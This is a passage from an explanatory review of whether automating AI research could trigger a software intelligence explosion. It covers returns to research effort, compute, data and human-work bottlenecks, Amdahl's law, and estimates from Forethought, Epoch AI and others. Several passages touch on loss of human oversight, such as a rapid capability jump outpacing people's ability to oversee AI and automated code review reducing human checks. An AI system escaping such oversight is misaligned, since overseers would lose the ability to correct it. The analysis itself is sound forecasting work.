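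But automation could still produce a large jump in research effort, which the two worked cases leave out because they start from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day, and dividing the daily total by this number gives the estimate. Chan and colleagues say it could be about ten times too high or too low, and they assume that AI systems with expert-level skill would cost no more to run than current ones.

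That many AI researchers would soon be short of chips for their experiments, so useful research effort might rise much less than the headcount. But even if it rose only tenfold, with *r* at 0.8, efficiency would at first grow ten times faster than before. It would rise almost 200-fold in the first year, equal to nearly five years of progress at the old pace. The growth rate would fall from the first day, but it would take more than three years to return to its level before automation, and by then efficiency would have risen 10,000-fold.

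This jump would fail the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but the difference might not matter to anyone trying to oversee the AI systems. So an *r* below 1 is only weakly reassuring if the last stages of automation come quickly. If they take many years, the jump is spread out and people have longer to adapt.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) first argues that companies could run far more automated researchers than they now have human ones, which would make progress much faster. It then treats as a separate question whether progress would keep accelerating.

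### More workers or better ones

In this model, A measures how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run, but the researchers never get smarter. Ord says it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion, and that "labour explosion" would be a more precise name.

Tadepalli questions the assumption that research depends only on the total quantity of labour. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. Similarly, a large number of weak AI systems might be unable to replace one strong system.

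One way to account for capability is to treat a smarter system as several ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues consider the case where all progress is in training efficiency, so the same chips produce a more capable model instead of more copies of the old one. The condition on *r* still holds if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to efficiency. They admit that this assumption is "potentially questionable", and it could be wrong in either direction. If capability counts for more than the assumption allows, the feedback loop is stronger than *r* indicates. Forethought thinks that new abilities have recently done much more than lower costs to make AI useful, and points to the training that turned text predictors into helpful assistants. Progress of this kind is harder to measure than falling costs.

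Ord regards the labour model as something like a lower bound. AI systems could always work on their own intelligence instead of their efficiency, so the best mixture of the two should do at least as well as efficiency alone. This seems right once AI can do every part of the research. Before then, improvements in efficiency may achieve little on their own.

Tadepalli's own model covers that earlier period. It divides AI research into many interdependent tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. If efficiency rises but capability doesn't, AI workers become abundant, but the tasks that still need people hold up the research. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would raise total research capacity only about sixfold, given Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can substitute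 for another. If capability rises but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and the weaker of the two limits the rate of growth in the long run.

This replaces the original condition on *r* with two conditions of the same form. It also means that growth can accelerate without AI research ever becoming fully automated, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough.

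Another weakness of the model is that it keeps λ the same whether there are a thousand researchers or a billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test a change before they know what to try next. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A million AI researchers would also need a way to share results and avoid repeating each other's work.

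Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which better tools and organisation can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. With other inputs fixed, an *r* below 1 still rules out an explosion in his model, but an *r* above 1 no longer guarantees one. He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

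### Loops through chips and revenue

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips. But AI companies keep buying more, partly with money they earn from AI, and AI helps to design the chips. Both create further feedback loops, which can make growth accelerate when software improvements alone would not.

Suppose that *r* for software is 0.8 and that, through the revenue loop, 1% more AI labour eventually brings in enough money for the company to own 0.3% more chips than it otherwise would. That 1% then leads to 0.8% more efficiency and 0.3% more chips. Because labour is computing power times efficiency, the two gains add up to about 1.1% more labour. This is larger than the initial 1% increase, so growth accelerates even though the software loop on its own would fade.

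Chip design adds a third term of the same kind, which measures how much more computing a chip does when more labour goes into designing it. The term is smaller if AI does only part of the design work. In this simplified model, growth accelerates when the terms add up to more than 1.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the general condition for explosive growth in a whole economy, where discoveries in one field make research in others more productive and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues show how to apply this to AI. They draw up a grid of elasticities for everything that accumulates, including algorithms, data and chips. Each entry gives the percentage by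 which 1% more of one thing speeds up the accumulation of another. The grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number, measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article about their paper, that if AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough to cause explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating tasks in chip research has the largest effect, because returns to research have diminished much less there than elsewhere. Automating one of these tasks does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. In the paper's simulation, automating all of software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else leads to a singularity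 within six years.

The 13% figure depends on the simple model's generous assumption that a company can always make up for a shortage of human work by adding enough AI work. If the human tasks are bottlenecks, each additional AI worker contributes less than the last, and the acceleration fades. Davidson and colleagues also point out that even if the threshold is low, an economy only just past it could take many decades to diverge, as in the software case with *r* at 1.01.

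The wider loops are also slower than the software loop, since someone has to build the chip factories. They require AI with a wider range of abilities. AI that excelled only at improving algorithms could drive the software loop, but the revenue loop requires AI that customers will pay for, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that these abilities may not improve together. The revenue loop doesn't have to wait for AI to transform the economy, however. It can run inside a single company whose sales pay for its next data centre, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of automating nearly all work, give the economic side even more weight. They find that machines able to produce more machines would raise growth dramatically on their own, whereas automated research would speed up the transformation but might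 not be enough to cause it.

Davidson and colleagues also find that even with real bottlenecks, growth can become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The tasks that still need people limit growth at any given moment, but there are fewer of them each year. Similarly, in Tadepalli's model with unlimited AI labour, each halving of the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling on research capacity about sixfold. The objection from human bottlenecks therefore succeeds only if some tasks continue to need people for a long time. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data yet on which research tasks those would be.

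## Whether research returns are high enough

A fully automated software loop speeds up only if the returns to research effort, *r*, are above 1. Nobody has run such a loop, so researchers estimate *r* from past research done by people. Most central estimates for AI are above 1, but the uncertainty is wide, and correcting for growth in computing power may bring them all below 1.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

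The simplest method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues do this for AI companies. They assume that efficiency triples each year. Their measure of research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They assume that this total triples too, since staff and chips have both been growing at about that rate. Continuous growth rates are logarithms, so:

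*r = ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.10 ÷ 1.10 = 1*

If research effort had only doubled each year, the same progress would have given 1.10 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.6.

This method is valid when efficiency and effort have both been growing at steady percentage rates, because the ratio of the two rates then equals λ/β. When growth is uneven, the estimate can be wrong. If a company stopped hiring, it would keep finding improvements for a while, and dividing by zero growth in effort would make the estimated *r* infinite. If a company suddenly started hiring faster, the resulting improvements would come later, so the estimate would at first be too low.

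Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recommend simple division only for rough estimates. When they have many years of data, they fit a version of Jones's equation that allows for random variation. When they have only a few data points, they use Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values for λ and β and narrows it as far as the data allow.

### Harder to find, but how much harder?

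The best-known evidence that research gets harder is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with results in computer chips, farming, medicine and other fields, and found that it took more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress.

For the US economy as a whole, they put *r* at about 0.32. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives a similar figure, 0.27. If AI software had similar returns, progress in a fully automated loop would slow quickly. With λ at 1, each doubling of efficiency would take more than four times as long as the one before.

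But ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays well above 1, as happened with Moore's law. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. The research effort behind this growth rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so *r* was roughly 5. Forethought cites similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though it thinks they may be somewhat too high. The 18-fold rise in effort is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than Thorstad suggests.

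Erdil and colleagues also question the figure for the whole economy. When they refitted the data, they got an *r* of about 0.25 but could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. It is hard to believe that research has no effect, and more likely that the measure is poor, since Bloom and his co-authors had to estimate the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of male graduates.

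### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to five kinds of software. Forethought reports their central estimates:

| Software | *r* |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a common type of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a type of logic problem | 3.5 |

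Chess has the best data. The program Stockfish has a detailed record of ratings from 2013 to 2024, and a gain of about 100 rating points is equivalent to doubling the computing power. Chess is also the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. Forethought considers image recognition more relevant to frontier AI, but the 90% range for that field runs from 0.8 to 2.4.

Forethought then adjusts for what such figures leave out. Improvements in post-training and in the software around a model multiply the gains from better training, which might double *r*. New capabilities that don't appear in efficiency figures might double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which it cuts to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and any one of them could move *r* across the threshold.

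The estimates researchers now cite most come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They measured research effort by the number of published papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. They compared the growth in papers with estimates of efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again using Bayesian inference.

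The central estimates for the three fields run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% range, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values above and below 1. This is moderate evidence that returns have been high enough, provided that paper counts track research effort and that the past growth in computing power doesn't matter.

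### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^0.39. Growth becomes 1.31 times as fast each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

They start from a recent estimate that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, when efficiency has risen roughly 370-fold. To keep the sum simple, they count nine doublings:

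*4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that the effective number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency, that *r* stays constant, and that no shortage of chips or data slows progress. It is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in research effort when a large AI workforce first takes over the research.

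The value of λ is a weaker point. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They explain that the data are too sparse to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If *r* is still 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes nearly two years when λ is 1 and more than three and a half years when λ is 0.5.

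### How fast algorithms have really improved

All these estimates of *r* depend on a figure for past gains in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article by Anson Ho, collects the available figures for language models. A 2024 study found a threefold gain each year, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 64. One from 2025 found a sixfold gain, and another found a sixteenfold gain. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

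The table shows what these gains would imply if research effort tripled each year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 3.6 |

Ho and Whitfill base their estimate for language models on the threefold figure, so a higher figure would also raise their *r*. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling every 4.5 months, which is a little over sixfold a year. Their projection therefore combines a fast estimate of current progress with returns that are partly based on a slower one. If efficiency only triples each year, the same calculation gives about two years and five months.

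The figures vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use. One method tracks the least training computation needed to reach a given level of performance. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would rise 240-million-fold.

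Even a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold improvement between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. That is hard to reconcile with their broadly similar designs. Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the difference. Some of the gain from data may be an accounting effect, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, and researchers usually count only the computation that trained the small model.

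Another explanation is that some algorithms help more at larger scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training an LSTM, an older kind of network, and a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 calculations gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, mostly from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

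If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scales. A company whose training runs stopped growing would get no further gains from that source, so estimates of *r* that credit all past progress to research effort are too high.

Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments stop at 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They did not test post-training. Ho also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily. Another reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that work at large scale because they expected more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories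 already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it at the frontier.

### Why past returns may be a poor guide

Measures of research effort have problems too. Paper counts for language models leave out ideas from neighbouring fields. Transformers, for example, use "residual connections", a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only staff and chips at AI companies leaves out universities, where both have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth rate of research effort and so raise *r*. Erdil and colleagues add that narrow measures of a young field can grow much faster than broad ones simply because they start from a smaller base.

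A newer problem is that AI now does some of the research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues say that research effort may now be growing much faster than the threefold rate they assume. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, a calculation with current data would give a lower *r*.

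AI systems doing research may also get different returns from people. The research organisation METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each 1% of extra speed cost roughly $2,500. The result for agents comes from a single run on one task, and better agents may keep finding improvements for longer. Still, it is a reason to be careful about assuming that AI systems would get the same returns as human researchers.

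Even if *r* is above 1 when AI takes over AI research, it may later fall. Forethought accepts that *r* must eventually reach zero as software approaches physical limits, but sees no reason for those limits to lie just beyond the first systems that can automate AI research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and 10^16. Chan and colleagues' projection requires only a 370-fold rise, so it may fall well within those limits.

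However, *r* could fall below 1 long before efficiency reached its limit. Forethought suggests that growing computing power may have kept past returns high by letting researchers find the easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, if *r* dropped to 1 after three doublings, progress would settle at a little over twice today's pace instead of reaching ten times.

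The most damaging objection is that researchers had more and more chips for their experiments throughout the period these estimates cover. Ho and Whitfill examined this using figures from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold a year. In 2024, it spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries. After adjusting for staff who don't do research and for other costs, they give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort and labour one-third. With efficiency tripling each year, *r* is about 0.96.

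That figure still assumes that the company keeps adding chips, but in a software loop the stock of chips is fixed and only labour grows. If labour has a weight of one-third, 1% more AI researchers would add only a third of 1% to research effort, so Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the estimate based on OpenAI's growth falls to about 0.3. Only the very top of the range for language models remains above 1.

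Forethought makes a smaller correction, dividing its estimates by about two, because more efficient software also means experiments need less computing power. The right correction depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations could afford to run that test at the scale of a frontier model.

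## Computing power, data and human work as bottlenecks

A software loop increases the number of AI researchers but not the supply of chips for experiments, real-world data, or people to direct and check the work. If any of these becomes a bottleneck, adding AI researchers achieves little. Premise 4 of the argument for catastrophe is that no such bottleneck will hold the process back.

### A thousand times the researchers, the same chips

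Researchers need experimental compute, the computing power to test their ideas. Once every experiment is as well designed as it can be, adding researchers won't produce more knowledge from the same chips. Since ideas also get harder to find, progress would then slow.

How soon this happens depends on whether researchers and chips are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as when a researcher saves computing power by stopping hopeless experiments early. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like drivers and lorries. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula combines the two inputs:

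*research effort = (½ × chips^ρ + ½ × researchers^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of the product of chips and researchers. The halves mean that 1% more chips and 1% more researchers are equally useful at the start. Suppose more efficient software lets a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers, while its chips for experiments stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | Ceiling with unlimited researchers |
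|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | none |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on progress that more or cleverer researchers cannot exceed. Researchers at Epoch AI took an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing and argued that a software loop with the same σ would stall before efficiency rose tenfold.

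Tom Davidson of Forethought disagrees in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He points out that such estimates usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI labour might grow many thousandfold. The estimates also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in their intelligence or speed. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company's progress would be if all its researchers were as good as its best, and the median answer was six times. He adds that a factory with too many workers reorganises over the years to make better use of them, and that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

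These are good reasons to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but they don't establish the right one. Davidson's own range for σ, between about 0.83 and 1, relies on his judgement that unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. Within that range, compute would probably not block the early stages of an intelligence explosion but might well stop the later ones. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

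A reader's comment on Davidson's post uses historical growth rates to argue that computing power and labour are not strong complements. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-millionfold, while the labour going into frontier research grew perhaps a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, labour would now be so scarce that extra chips would be almost worthless, yet AI companies keep spending heavily on them. The argument is persuasive if the relevant input is raw computing power, but much less so if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs have also grown enormously.

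### Evidence from four AI companies

The only direct estimates of σ for AI research give opposite answers for this reason. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. This gave them 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They estimated headcounts, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power each company used for research.

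Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If a company then doubles its compute per employee, σ is 1, and if the company quadruples it, σ is 2. The larger the response, the more easily the company can replace one input with the other.

In Whitfill and Wu's first version, the two inputs are people and raw computing power, and they estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute would lead a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. In the second version, the inputs are people and near-frontier experiments, which they count by dividing a company's research compute by the compute in its training runs. This time they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that people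 and experiments are perfect complements.

Both results come from the same spending pattern. Compute took up a growing share of the companies' budgets while each calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, which is what one expects if compute and human work are substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, as one would expect if the two are complements.

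The conditions for an explosion in the software loop depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and growth speeds up when *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as knowledge accumulates, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. Ho and Whitfill's correction, which divides *r* by three, applies when σ is exactly 1.

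The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed the same over time, but outsiders don't know whether it did. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way.

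### Must experiments grow with the frontier?

Forethought's smaller correction to *r* relied on more efficient algorithms reducing the compute each experiment needs. This helps if researchers can keep learning from models of a given ability, but not if they need to experiment close to the frontier, because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more capable. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers can run the same number of experiments that each use 1% of the compute in a full training run, however good the algorithms get.

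Some evidence suggests that researchers do need large experiments. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of transformers over older networks grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team at the University of Chicago asked whether better algorithms alone could drive a fast takeoff. They found, roughly, that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

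On the other side, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and that more research might improve these methods. Davidson argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a real difficulty for the idea of a strict bottleneck, but not a conclusive one, because discoveries may depend on what a few leading companies can run, and their share of the world's chips may have grown.

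Extrapolation from small experiments can sustain an acceleration only if it keeps improving. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from a full-sized one, they could run a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. The bottleneck loosens further only if the experiments keep shrinking relative to frontier runs, for example to a ten-thousandth of the size.

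Ho and Whitfill's proposed test of whether small-scale results carry over to large training runs would therefore have to be repeated over several generations of algorithms. Each time, researchers would predict the results of large runs from small ones, and they would check whether the gap in scale they can bridge is widening.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of both labour and compute. That is expensive, so they propose using AI agents in place of human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

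The survey would need very precise answers. In the formula above, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could reliably tell these increases apart. With ten times as many researchers, effort would rise to 1.8 times its starting level if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if σ is 2. Large changes in the number of researchers are therefore much more informative, and companies could make them far more easily with AI agents than with people.

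### Automatic checking and slow feedback

A shortage of data could limit recursive self-improvement even if there are enough chips. Language models have learned mostly from internet text and examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

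Developers have found a way around the data bottleneck in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. A model attempts a problem many times, a program discards the failed attempts, and the next model trains on the rest. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares the method to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. The method has worked very well. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026 that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check.

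According to Transformer, developers of self-driving cars also used self-play, but the work took decades because safety and practical constraints limit how fast a car can learn from each attempt. Medicine is slower still in some respects, because observing a drug's effects over forty years takes at least that long.

In AI research, an agent can find out within minutes whether a change makes a program faster, but it may have to wait months to learn whether a new design is better at full scale. Much of what good researchers know about planning a programme of work or running an enormous computing cluster also isn't written down. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data on such skills will slow an intelligence explosion because it affects AI research itself. He thinks that even ambitious schemes to record experts at work would take months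 to produce enough data, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years.

Experts are also scarce. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model can practise and be scored. Some of these train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Designing them takes people skilled at attacking AI systems, and McIntyre says the number available to hire is limited.

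Davidson is more optimistic and expects AI systems to discover ways of learning from much less data. The human brain proves this is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the experience that Waymo's self-driving cars needed. An algorithm that learned so efficiently could pick up law or medicine from a modest number of examples. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and Davidson expects the market to overcome the remaining shortages.

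The example of the teenager shows that better learning algorithms can exist, but not that an automated laboratory would find one within months. Reed thinks automated researchers will be worst at inventing new approaches. Past progress doesn't settle the question, because researchers disagree about what caused it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, and an essay that argues most of it came from better data. They add that filtering poor text out of a training set seems to be a one-time gain. However, AI systems may be able to keep producing practice tasks for post-training.

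### Amdahl's law and the work left to people

The third possible bottleneck is work that AI can't yet do. Thorstad's point that one slow part can hold up a whole process has a formula, Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)*

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: nine for writing code and running experiments, and one for people to choose what to test and judge the results. If AI does the nine weeks' work ten times as fast, the whole project becomes 5.3 times as fast, and if AI does it a hundred times as fast, the project becomes 9.2 times as fast. Even if that work became instantaneous, the project would still take a week, so it could be at most ten times as fast unless something also shortened the week of human work.

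Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because engineers could not keep up with the growing amount of code Claude wrote. Employees working with Claude also came up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company could pursue.

Anthropic responded to the first problem by having Claude review every proposed change as well. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Automated review relieves the bottleneck, but code review is also one way people notice a model's mistakes, so automating it to save time gives up some oversight.

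Anthropic argues that AI progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research taste, because each researcher could direct far more work. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. This is a good argument for a large speed-up. But if people always had to do the same share of the work, Amdahl's law would allow only a single jump in speed, not continuing acceleration.

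The law is also stricter than real research may be. It assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for missing work on another. Tadepalli's model relaxes this assumption, and its ceiling on research capacity is:

*(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))*

Here σ measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0, the maximum speed-up is ten times, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the maximum is about 370 times. As an example of substitution, a laboratory short of people with good taste might test every plausible idea rather than ask them to pick the best. That would take many experiments, so the laboratory could run short of chips instead.

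The share of work left to people is also likely to shrink. Tadepalli estimates how fast using METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can take over every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

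If people now did 10% of the work, three doublings of the horizon would reduce their share to 4%, then 1.6%, then 0.7%. The maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 times to about 25, 60 and then 150 times. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software, so with a fixed stock of chips each doubling would take a little over nine months.

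He then compares this rate with the growth in research effort that produced it. The resulting measure of capability returns works like *r* and must exceed 1 for a software explosion. His central estimate is 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22). The matching estimate for efficiency, which determines how many AI workers the chips can run, is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible values, capability returns were high enough 85% of the time and efficiency returns 56% of the time. Both were high enough in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

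On these estimates, human work is a less likely obstacle than a shortage of AI workers. The result depends heavily on the assumption that longer tasks are harder to automate. A research director may take only ten minutes to decide which project to fund, yet that decision may be among the last things a company hands over to AI. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours, although the best systems now complete some tasks that take people days. If even 1% of the work stayed with people permanently, the strict form of Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at a factor of 100. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show that a laboratory with enough AI workers would have enough chips to test their ideas.

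### Faster at AI research, but not at everything

AI progress may become lopsided if systems learn quickly where a computer can check the answer and slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues represent this by dividing capability into *narrow* capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and *broad* capability, which is useful in the wider economy. The software loop depends only on narrow capability, so broad capability doesn't appear in the condition for acceleration.

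Better algorithms may still improve broad capability, but its progress accelerates only if the benefit doesn't shrink too fast. Take the earlier case where *r* is 1.5 and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 26% with each doubling. Suppose the gain in broad capability from 1% more efficiency falls by 30% over the same doubling, perhaps because real-world data is running short. Broad progress then slows by about 12% (1.26 × 0.7 = 0.88), even though algorithms are improving faster.

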